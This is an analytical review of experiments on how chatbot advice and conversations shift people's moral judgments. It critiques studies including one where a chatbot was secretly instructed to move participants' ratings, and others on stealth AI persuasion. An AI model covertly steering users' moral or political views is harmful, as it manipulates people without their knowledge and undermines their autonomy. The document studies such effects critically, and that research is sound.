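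If giving reasons adds nothing to the advice's effect, the change in people's choices is hard to describe as a correction or a value shift. A bare recommendation contains no new fact about the dilemma and no consideration to weigh differently. People may take the recommendation itself as evidence of what is right, as they would a wise friend's advice, but then the advisor's record would probably have mattered more than it did.

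Landes and colleagues' questionnaire provides further evidence that awareness measures are unreliable. People who read sensible reasons reported rethinking their answer more than people who read none, but their answers did not shift reliably more. All three groups were equally inclined to say they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, even though one group had moved in the opposite direction from the other two.

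### Reversals without a control group

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to rate both trolley sacrifices from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded participants of each answer and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view. Participants read the argument aloud and then rated the sacrifice again.

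About a third of the participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, 32% on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge. The figures were 39% and 41% among the older adults and 23% and 32% among the students, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On both dilemmas, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. This fits a hunch of Ostermaier, one of the researchers behind the first trolley experiment, that people who are less certain what to do are easier to influence (Jørgensen, 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*).

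The reversal rate doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because everyone saw a counterargument. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that the same argument from a person might have worked just as well. The study also had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument. Someone who wavers between 3 and 4 can cross the midpoint without being persuaded, and because the AI always opposed the first answer, every such crossing counted as agreement with it. If 15% of people would have crossed anyway, the counterarguments would account for only about 17 to 22 percentage points. Participants may also have thought a different answer was wanted, because an experimenter reminded them of their first answer before they saw an objection.

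In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their answers scored lower on nearly every cognitive test. Tamura and colleagues think that such people may rely on the AI to save themselves effort. But they might also give less consistent answers whenever they face the same hard question twice. Testing this would require a group that answered twice without a counterargument, which the study lacked.

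### When the wording of a question decides the advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a pattern in the inconsistency that started this research. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, they compared several models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured inaction more often than people did. In a second study, with 490 human participants, every model tested except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show, so rephrasing a question could reverse the action a model recommended. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared when the team used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate.

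Ruth could ask "Should I move my mother into a care home?" or "Should I keep my mother at home?" A model that leans towards "no" would tend to advise her to keep her mother at home in reply to the first question and to move her in reply to the second. A model with omission bias would favour whatever happens if Ruth does nothing, which depends on the circumstances she describes. Her mother would stay at home if she is living there now, but would move into a care home if she is in hospital with a place already booked.

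A model can therefore pass a framing effect on to someone who is not susceptible to it herself. In the medical trials, patients reacted directly to the wording of a risk. Here the user's wording changes the advice, which then changes the user's judgment. Suppose that rephrasing a question reverses the recommendation for 40 of every 100 people who ask. If the advice is as influential as ChatGPT's was in the bridge dilemma, where 38% of people would have followed it whichever way it went, about 15 of the 100 would reach a different judgment because of the phrasing. None of them would notice, since each reads only one reply. Nobody has yet tested both steps in a single experiment, with people phrasing their own questions, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

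A steadier model would reduce this problem, but its advice would push everyone the same way, whereas much of the effect of randomly varying advice cancels out across a population. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put two questions 1,000 times each to two OpenAI models from 2024. Asked whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "yes" 42% of the time and "no" 31% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer otherwise. The newer o1-mini, which worked through a problem before replying, said "yes" 99% of the time. In the footbridge problem, GPT-4o never advised pushing the man, but o1-mini did so in 40% of its replies.

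Both models are now obsolete, and the researchers used only one wording for each dilemma, so we can learn little about current chatbots from their figures. Results also depend on how researchers phrase their prompts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, with better prompting, models identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as human experts. Most users don't prompt that carefully, and a model that can weigh reasons well might still answer Ruth's two questions differently.

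### What one dilemma cannot show

A person's answer to a single trolley problem can change for several reasons. Someone who comes to approve of pushing a stranger in front of the trolley may now care more about the number of lives saved, or less about using a person as a means. They may have changed a factual belief and no longer doubt that a body could stop a trolley. Or they may have accepted the advice to get the question over with. A single yes or no can't distinguish between these explanations, though scoring answers to many dilemmas can separate some of them.

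The choice of dilemma also affects how much influence a study finds. In Ikeda's survey, people without advice were evenly split on the switch dilemma, so many of them may have been close to changing sides. More than three-quarters rejected the sacrifice in the bridge dilemma, where an argument could have weakened their conviction without changing a yes-or-no answer. A rating scale would detect this, but the bridge dilemma would still differ from Ruth's decision, which involves someone she loves and consequences she will have to live with.

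Each participant in the first trolley experiment judged only one dilemma, so the experiment could not show whether the advice changed more than one answer. A simple test would have been to give some people advice about the switch and then have them judge the bridge without further advice. The bridge would then have been a held-out dilemma, meaning one never discussed with the advisor. If people advised to divert the trolley had also become more willing to push the stranger, that would have been some evidence of a value shift. The evidence would have been stronger if the second case had not involved a trolley, because people may answer two similar dilemmas the same way just to be consistent.

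## A five-minute chatbot conversation and the problem of regression to the mean

The trolley experiments recorded people's judgments within minutes of the advice, so they can't show whether the effect lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their judgments again two weeks later. They also replaced the trolley dilemmas with milder wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

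The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, completed eight rounds, each about a different wrongdoing. In each round, they rated how immoral the wrongdoing was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. Then they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and gave both ratings again.

In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the case with participants under secret instructions to move their immorality rating. It had to lower a first rating above 5, for instance by asking about the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure of the situation, and raise one below 5 by dwelling on foreseeable harm or neglected alternatives. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, the control condition, participants made small talk with a chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they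 preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 47 people** | | | |
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| **The 26 people pushed both ways** | | | |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
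| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The second group is smaller because the other 21 people had rated all the cases they discussed 5 or higher. Teng and colleagues conclude that chatbot conversations can shift "core moral values", and that the shifts last at least two weeks and grow stronger.

Punishment ratings moved less. Where the chatbot had pushed towards strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 straight after the chat and 4.25 two weeks later, but only the two-week rise was statistically reliable (p = 0.039). Where it had pushed towards leniency, they fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then to 6.23, which could be chance. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality and never mentioned punishment, and that people decide on punishment partly by a separate process.

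### Why high and low ratings drift back

Bland, a medical statistician, describes a trial of borage oil for eczema. Patients joined when their symptoms were bad enough that they saw a doctor, and over the following weeks their average symptom score fell whether or not they were taking the oil. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first measurements to be less extreme when repeated, even without any outside influence.

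Regression to the mean affects moral ratings because a rating reflects both a person's usual view and chance factors, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. If we select the ratings of 8 and 9, we include many that chance factors raised, and those same factors are unlikely to recur. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up a subgroup chosen for its first score. Teng and colleagues followed up a high and a low subgroup chosen this way, and the chatbot pushed each group's ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway.

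If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected size of the drift depends on the correlation between first and second ratings:

expected second rating = mean + correlation × (first rating − mean)

Suppose the mean rating is 5.6 and the correlation between first and later ratings is 0.7. Ratings that first average 7.5 would then average about 6.9 (5.6 + 0.7 × 1.9) when repeated, even without persuasion. The actual ratings that the chatbot pushed towards leniency averaged 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings that first average 3.2 would rise to about 3.9, but the ones the chatbot pushed towards strictness rose to 4.7. On these assumptions, regression to the mean could account for nearly all of the two-week change towards leniency but less than half of the change towards strictness.

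The 0.7 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and the average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Without any advice, about half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. The mean is less certain. It was about 5.6 in the small-talk rounds, but Teng and colleagues also give 6.06 as the average initial rating of the people who returned. With a mean of 6.06, ratings of 7.5 would drift only to about 7.1.

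Drift may also help explain the weaker results for punishment. The first immorality rating determined which way the chatbot pushed, so immorality ratings were the most prone to drift. Punishment ratings would drift only as far as the same passing mood had affected both answers.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that other students' average rating was on the screen but invisible. A computer set each invisible average equal to the student's own rating or up to three points above or below it. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved towards the averages they had never seen (p < 0.001). Because the scale had only eight points, a face first rated 8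 could not get a higher average. High first ratings therefore tended to be paired with lower averages and low ones with higher averages, which are the directions regression to the mean would move them anyway. When Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared (p = 0.85).

They could make that comparison because some faces rated 6 were given a higher average and others a lower one. Teng and colleagues' chatbot pushed every 6 down and every 4 up, so only cases first rated exactly 5 were pushed in both directions. Only the small-talk rounds can show how much of the change is drift.

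Drift and real influence can occur together. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, gave a similar task to 54 women, only half of whom saw a group rating. Ratings moved towards the group's in both halves, but further among the women who saw it. The researchers used the women who hadn't seen it to estimate how far a face with any given first rating would drift, then subtracted that drift from the changes among the women who had. Teng and colleagues could use their small-talk rounds to make the same correction.

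Correcting for regression to the mean would also affect their comparison with human influence. They cite a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu, in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days, and suggest that AI persuasion may last longer. But Yu and Chen explain that an apparent effect at three months in that study disappeared once the researchers made this correction. The two-week averages for the chatbot are uncorrected, so they still include any drift toward the mean.

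### A persuasion index that counts drift as success

Teng and colleagues summarised both directions in one number, a persuasion index, which is the change in a rating divided by the first rating. For cases discussed with the chatbot, they counted any change in the intended direction as positive, whether the rating rose or fell. For small-talk cases, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative.

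If nobody is persuaded but ratings drift, an 8 might become a 7 and a 3 might become a 4. In the persuasion condition, both changes count as successes and score 1/8 and 1/3, for an average of 0.23. In the small-talk condition, the fall counts as negative, so the average is 0.10. The index is more than twice as high in the persuasion condition, although the changes in ratings are identical.

The actual index was 0.087 after persuasion and −0.020 after small talk (p < 0.001). Two weeks later, the values were 0.158 and 0.030 (p = 0.043). Some of each gap could come from the scoring. A fairer method would score each small-talk case by the direction in which the chatbot would have pushed it.

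### What happened to the matched controls

Teng and colleagues address regression to the mean in their supplement. They split the small-talk cases into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compare each group with the cases that the chatbot pushed from the same side of the scale.

Straight after the chat, ratings of the discussed cases had changed reliably, while neither set of controls had. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). Other evidence also suggests that ratings drift little within a single session. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after most of them discussed it aloud with GPT-4o. Unlike Teng and colleagues, they assigned the chatbot's stance at random. In a control group that only recorded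 its own views, first and second answers correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, regression to the mean would lower ratings averaging 7.5 to about 7.4, but the Hong Kong ratings fell to 7.0. People may have firmer views on feminism than on a one-sentence story about a manager, but the Hong Kong conversations probably had an immediate effect.

The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high-rated controls fell (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts. The cases pushed towards leniency did not fall reliably, and the two patterns differed (p = 0.033). Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if the controls fell further than the persuaded ratings, the gap between them shrank, as it would if the effect of the conversation were fading.

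How much of the gap remained depends on how far the control group's ratings fell, but the supplement doesn't report average ratings for that group. The table shows two hypothetical cases alongside the real averages.

| | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency (real) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| High-rated controls, if most of the effect fades (invented) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
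| High-rated controls, if most of it lasts (invented) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

In both versions the control ratings fall more than the persuaded ratings between the second and third columns, so either could produce the reported result. The conversation's effect shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1 in the first version and to 0.4 in the second. To tell the two versions apart, Teng and colleagues would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third with the same change in the matched controls. In their supplement, they test only the change after the conversation.

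The equivalent test for strictness included only 19 people, judging by its degrees of freedom. The low-rated controls drifted upwards, and the difference between conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Still, the total rise of 1.5 points is about twice the drift in the illustration, so part of this effect may well have lasted.

Some fading of the effect would be normal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that when British adults discussed politics with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

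### Checking the effect sizes

The claim that the effect grew stronger rests on Cohen's d. The abstract gives values of 0.735 to 1.576 right after the chat and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later, though the results section gives the last figure as 2.269. But the researchers' own tests found no reliable difference between the second and third ratings in either direction.

When the same people are measured twice, one common version of d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of people gives the same answer, so readers can check published values. For the persuasion index straight after the chat, t was 3.514 with 51 people, which gives a d of 0.49, but Teng and colleagues report 0.181. Two weeks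 later, t was 2.081 with 45 people, which gives 0.31, but they report 0.413. The reported d more than doubles over the two weeks, while the recalculated d falls by more than a third.

They probably reported the denominator of d instead of d itself. Their 0.413 matches the standard deviation of the differences. The same mistake would explain the values in the abstract. If each of those is really a standard deviation, the t statistics it implies nearly reproduce the published p-values. Dividing the average change by that standard deviation then gives d.

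| | Average change (points) | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness, straight after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Strictness, two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| Leniency, straight after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| Leniency, two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

On this reading, people's changes became more varied over the two weeks, and the standardised effect did not grow. The recalculated values are still respectable, but they measure change from the first rating, so they include any drift. They also aren't directly comparable with the d from a trial that compares separate groups, because that d is calculated by dividing by the spread of people's scores instead of the spread of their changes.

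### What small talk leaves uncontrolled

Someone who chats about cats for five minutes is not thinking about the manager and his relative. The persuasive chatbot asked people to explain their rating, and that alone might move someone from a hasty 8 to a 7. Because the chatbot always pushed people away from the ends of the scale, any second thoughts that made them more moderate would look like successful persuasion.

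An unrelated conversation is still a good way to measure drift. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue against it. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, so regression explains little of that result. To find out what in the conversation mattered, the researchers needed conditions in which the AI discussed the theory. In a separate experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation but by only 3.8 when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, so most of the effect depended on the arguments.

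Another option is to have people reflect without a persuader, as Frantzi and colleagues did by asking their control group to record its views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants spent seven minutes before a group policy discussion doing one of three things: using an AI instructed to prompt reflection neutrally, writing on their own, or watching an irrelevant video. Comparing the AI and writing groups shows what the AI adds to reflection, and comparing the writing and video groups shows what reflection does by itself.

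A neutral chatbot is hard to build. In the feminism experiment, one group talked to GPT-4o, which had not been assigned a stance, and their opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, relative to the control group. If Teng and colleagues had added a chatbot that discussed each case without instructions to persuade, it might also have had a slant. Having participants write about each case without a chatbot would have been a safer comparison.

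The evidence that participants were unaware of the persuasion is indirect. They rated the persuasive and small-talk chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that they had not noticed the attempt. But people can like a chatbot while noticing that it keeps making excuses for the manager. Ratings of convincingness also may not track influence. Frantzi and colleagues' participants found the chatbot about equally persuasive whichever stance it took, although it shifted opinions much more in one direction than the other. Asking people what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have provided better evidence, even though people often misjudge how much advice has influenced them.

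Secrecy may not have been important to the effect. Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief fell by 9.1 points, not reliably less than the 10.9 in the usual condition. The assigned topic may matter more. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares hidden persuasion over eight weeks, which barely moved people, with a single open conversation on an assigned issue, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The Hong Kong participants did not know about the chatbot's instructions, but they too discussed an assigned case, which they had just rated.

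Even a lasting change in these ratings would be weak evidence of a value shift. The third questionnaire repeated the same eight cases and included no new ones to test whether the change carried over. The stories also leave out much, so someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may have imagined that he was under pressure from his own boss. And 26 people became stricter on average about some cases and more lenient about others, depending on the initial ratings. A change in how much someone cares about fairness, for example, should move their ratings of unfair acts in the same direction.

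## Chatbots built on rival moral theories and a test that separates two inclinations

In the Hong Kong study, a person's first rating decided which way the chatbot pushed. In two experiments published in April 2026, Lyu and colleagues instead randomly assigned people to a version of GPT-4o prompted to argue either from duties or from consequences. They scored people's answers across 20 dilemmas rather than one. Answers may still drift when people repeat a test, but the drift should be about the same in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

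One chatbot followed deontology, which holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would prevent greater harm. The other followed utilitarianism, which would allow such an act if it had the best overall consequences.

### Two scores from twenty dilemmas

An answer to the bridge dilemma reflects both concern for the five people on the track and reluctance to kill the stranger. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated the two inclinations using process dissociation, a method from memory research that compares cases where two tendencies agree with cases where they conflict. They wrote ten dilemmas, each in two versions.

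*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) quotes one of them. A driver is about to hit a mother carrying a child and can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. This version is incongruent because the two theories disagree about swerving, which harms someone but saves more people than it hurts. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old woman's place, and both theories reject swerving. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes another pair, in which townspeople and a baby who is about to cry are hiding from soldiers. Someone could smother the baby to save the townspeople from being murdered (incongruent) or from forced labour (congruent).

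The method treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability U, a person decides by comparing outcomes, and so rejects the harm in a congruent dilemma and accepts it in an incongruent one. If that doesn't happen, then with probability D the person rejects the act because it is harmful, whichever version it is. If neither happens, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

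rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

U is the rate of rejecting harm in congruent dilemmas minus the rate in incongruent ones. D is the incongruent rate divided by (1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in eight of the ten congruent dilemmas and five of the ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and a D of 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71.

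These figures are realistic. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020) gave nine of the ten pairs to 1,010 people. On average, participants rejected the harm in 76% of congruent dilemmas and 43% of incongruent ones. A person with those rates would have a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.64.

Advice can change one score and leave the other alone, as this invented example shows.

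| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Becomes more averse to causing harm | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Copies the consequence chatbot in 40% of cases | 88% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Copies the duty chatbot in 40% of cases | 88% | 70% | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The person in the last two rows has the same inclinations as before but repeats the chatbot's verdict in two cases out of five. A chatbot that consistently applies duty-based rules opposes the harm in all 20 dilemmas, so copying it raises both rejection rates, which raises D and lowers U. A chatbot that consistently judges by consequences opposes the harm in the ten congruent dilemmas and supports it in the ten incongruent ones. Copying it raises U but leaves D unchanged, however often the person does it, because the incongruent rejection rate and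 (1 − U) shrink in the same proportion.

### What the chatbots changed

In Study 1, 124 people answered the 20 dilemmas three times. They first answered alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then gave their own judgment, and two weeks after that they answered alone again. Their scores are in standardised units, so 0 is about average and 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

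| | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D (rejecting harm)** | | | |
| Duty chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| **U (maximising good outcomes)** | | | |
| Duty chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups started out almost identical. With the chatbots, they differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 on D and 0.98 on U, both conventionally considered large. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for U but understates the change for D, where the difference had shrunk by about two-fifths.

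Study 1 had no group that answered without AI. It shows that the two chatbots made people's answers diverge, but not how far either one moved people from the answers they would have given anyway. Study 2 randomly assigned 274 Americans to the duty chatbot, the consequence chatbot or a control group that answered the same dilemmas alone, and measured everyone once. People in the two chatbot groups averaged about 56 exchanges each, or nearly three per dilemma.

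| | Duty chatbot | Consequence chatbot | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (rejecting harm) | 0.45 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| U (maximising good outcomes) | −0.59 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Compared with the control group, the duty chatbot raised D (d = 0.77) and lowered U by almost as much (d = −0.75). The consequence chatbot raised U (d = 0.67) and had no detectable effect on D (d = −0.10). The control group didn't discuss the dilemmas, so some of each difference might come from the chatbot groups thinking about them for longer. But longer thought can't by itself explain why U rose with one chatbot and fell with the other.

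Copying produces the same pattern in the invented example, so Study 2's results don't show whether people adopted a chatbot's way of thinking or repeated its verdicts. Copying fits Study 1 less well, because the duty chatbot raised D by 0.83 while U fell by only 0.16. That looks more like the second row of the example, where someone becomes more averse to causing harm.

Other evidence suggests that arguments from consequences don't always work. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice with explanations on nine sacrificial dilemmas. Advice based on duties reliably changed their choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Lyu and colleagues' participants could question the chatbot and met the same line of argument repeatedly across dilemmas, which may be why the chatbot influenced them more.

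### Who dropped out of the averages

Of the 160 people who began Study 1, 34 (21%) didn't complete all three waves. Those who left before the second wave did not bias the comparison, because the researchers had not yet assigned them to a chatbot. Later dropouts could have biased it if, for example, people who disliked the duty chatbot's arguments were less likely to return. The remaining participants would then look more persuaded than the whole group was.

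Lyu and colleagues also removed people whose answers were fully utilitarian, meaning that they rejected every congruent harm and accepted every incongruent one. For these people U is 1, which makes D undefined (0 divided by 0). The rule removed one person from Study 1 and four from Study 2. But it was applied to answers people gave after talking to the chatbots, and the consequence chatbot was meant to produce exactly those answers. Excluding people based on an outcome of the treatment weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

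Excluding these people probably had only a small effect here, making the consequence chatbot look slightly less influential than it was. If the 85 people left in its group had an average U of 0.50, putting back all four excluded people, each with a U of 1, would raise the average only to 0.52. There was no need to drop them from the analysis of U, since U is well defined for them.

Another 22 people in Study 2 failed an attention check. The published test statistics imply final groups of 92 for the duty chatbot, 85 for the consequence chatbot and 97 for the control. If each group began with the planned 100, the chatbot groups lost 8 and 15 people and the control group lost 3, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. But random assignment often creates groups of unequal size, so the groups may not have started at 100 each, and the losses may have been even.

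### What the two scores leave out

Conway and Gawronski found early support for treating the two inclinations as separate. Giving people a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, and prompting them to feel empathy raised D but not U. The two scores are also nearly uncorrelated across people.

Kunnari and colleagues doubt that this lack of correlation means much. The formula for D contains U, so a change in one limits the values the other can take. When they generated 10,000 sets of random answers, which reflect no moral inclinations, U and D were still uncorrelated. The scores were also unreliable. When they split the dilemmas in half and scored each half separately, a person's two scores agreed poorly, with an estimated reliability of 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

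Some of the noise comes from the dilemmas, and the formula counts all ten pairs equally. One pair involves killing the young Adolf Hitler to prevent the Second World War and, in the congruent version, killing a child who will grow up to be a kidnapper. About a quarter of people accepted the killing in the congruent version. Kunnari and colleagues think these people more likely misjudged the intended benefits than saw little wrong with murder. In the abortion pair, 74% accepted the act in both versions, perhaps because many people recognise no rule against it.

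These faults matter less when researchers compare the averages of randomly assigned groups, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out. They matter more when researchers relate each person's score to that person's other opinions, as Lyu and colleagues do in their analysis of policy views.

In all 20 dilemmas, the choice is between doing something harmful and doing nothing, so someone who dislikes taking any action will look like someone who objects to harm. This problem affects group averages as well. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) introduced the CNI model, which adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. The model estimates three quantities: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

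*On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) describes how the model works. Each basic dilemma comes in four versions, because the norm either forbids or requires the act and the benefits are either larger or smaller than the harms. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient to give the organs to others, or could stop a colleague from doing so. Depending on the benefits, 20% to 26% of people in the first study chose to kill the patient, and 67% to 78% chose to stop the colleague. People who merely preferred inaction would have done neither.

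The CNI model's extra dilemma versions can change how a result is interpreted. With process dissociation, a distracting task seemed to make people less concerned with outcomes. With the CNI model, two studies found no reliable change in C, the measure of sensitivity to consequences. Instead, the general preference for inaction rose from 0.47 to 0.52 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.55 in the other, where 0.5 means no preference between action and inaction.

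Gawronski and colleagues point out that when a norm forbids the act, a preference for inaction raises D and lowers U. The duty chatbot also raised D and lowered U in Study 2. It may have made people care more about the rule against harm, or it may only have made them more inclined to say no.

Baron and Goodwin (2020) reject that contrast in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. "First, do no harm" is a duty-based rule, and someone who follows it will be reluctant to act whenever action could hurt somebody. On their view, a chatbot that makes people more reluctant to act has made them more deontological. They also object that the reversed dilemmas change more than whether the norm forbids or requires the act. The rule against killing a patient is much stronger than any rule that requires a surgeon to stop a colleague, and interfering with a colleague has drawbacks of its own.

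Gawronski and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They agree that avoiding action can count as deontological, and they found that one of their six basic dilemmas, about paying a ransom, didn't work as intended. Leaving that dilemma out changed the statistical conclusion in only one of 24 comparisons. But they maintain that a person who does nothing in every case differs from one who refuses to kill and also steps in to prevent a killing.

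That difference matters for a study of advice, whatever we call the two patterns. A chatbot that strengthens people's sense of duty should make them more willing to act when duty demands it, while one that only teaches them to say no should make them less willing. Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas did not test this. Gawronski acknowledged in a discussion on the Minds Online site that the CNI model has too few dilemmas to give each person a score. Researchers could still use it to compare groups.

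### From dilemmas to policies

After the dilemmas, everyone in Study 2 read 11 proposals that their local government was supposedly considering. These included legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation after death, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. Participants rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how likely they were to vote for it, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

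Lyu and colleagues report that the duty chatbot raised D, and that higher D was associated with less support. Through D, the chatbot was linked to lower voting intentions for all 11 proposals and lower agreement with all except the death penalty. The estimated reductions in agreement ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on the seven-point scale. The consequence chatbot raised U, but U showed no such link to any policy.

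This analysis, called mediation, multiplies the effect of the chatbot on D by the relation between D and a policy rating among people who had the same treatment. The product is the indirect effect. For agreement with abortion rights, the indirect effect of the duty chatbot was −0.52. The chatbot raised D by 0.63 compared with the control group, so the relation between D and the rating must be about −0.8. This means that people whose D was one unit higher agreed with abortion rights about 0.8 points less than others in the same group with the same U.

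Random assignment supports only the first number. Nobody randomly gave people a high or low D, so those with high scores may differ in other ways that affect their politics. Religious people tend to have higher D scores, as Kunnari and colleagues note, and they are also more likely to oppose abortion and euthanasia. If religion explains both, using a chatbot to raise someone's D might not change their view of abortion. A habit of answering "no" would also link high D scores to opposition, since it raises D and lowers support for every proposal on the list.

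The total effect doesn't have this weakness. It is the average policy rating in the duty group minus the average in the control group, and random assignment supports it directly. The total and indirect effects can differ. If both groups gave a proposal an average rating of 4.0, the total effect would be zero, but the analysis could still find an indirect effect of −0.5 through D, offset by an effect of +0.5 through other routes. Someone who saw only the indirect effect would think the chatbot had turned people against the policy, when average support hadn't changed. Lyu and colleagues' article reports only the indirect effects on policy views and leaves the full analyses to a supplement, so its claim that the chatbot reshaped those views rests on the weaker kind of evidence.

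Some of the proposals were also close to what people had just discussed. Conway and Gawronski's dilemmas, which Lyu and colleagues appear to have used, include ones about abortion, a vaccine and torture. The two largest indirect effects on agreement were for abortion rights and compulsory vaccination. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue against a risky vaccine might oppose a vaccine mandate without changing how they weigh duties in general.

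A stronger commitment to not harming people would explain why the duty group turned against torture, but it less clearly explains why the group turned against a ban on guns. Lyu and colleagues, who had predicted this result, suggest that people with stronger deontological inclinations avoid responsibility for harm and so prefer to leave existing policies alone. But every proposal was new, so supporting one always meant supporting a change. If half of them had been proposals to repeal an existing policy, the researchers could have seen whether people objected to the policies themselves or to change of any kind.

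The result for the consequence chatbot is harder to explain as a value shift. Compulsory organ donation would save lives without killing anyone, so we might expect people who had come to care more about good outcomes to support it more. The estimated indirect effect was 0.02 points (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.24). Lyu and colleagues reply that people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be. Another possible explanation is that U measures something narrower than concern for the general good. Kunnari and colleagues cite evidence that people with a high U are no more likely than others to think we are obliged to do as much good as possible.

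### Internalised or remembered

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the effects reflect "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement", mainly because the effects lasted two weeks. They reason that people who had only gone along with a chatbot would have returned to their old answers once it was gone.

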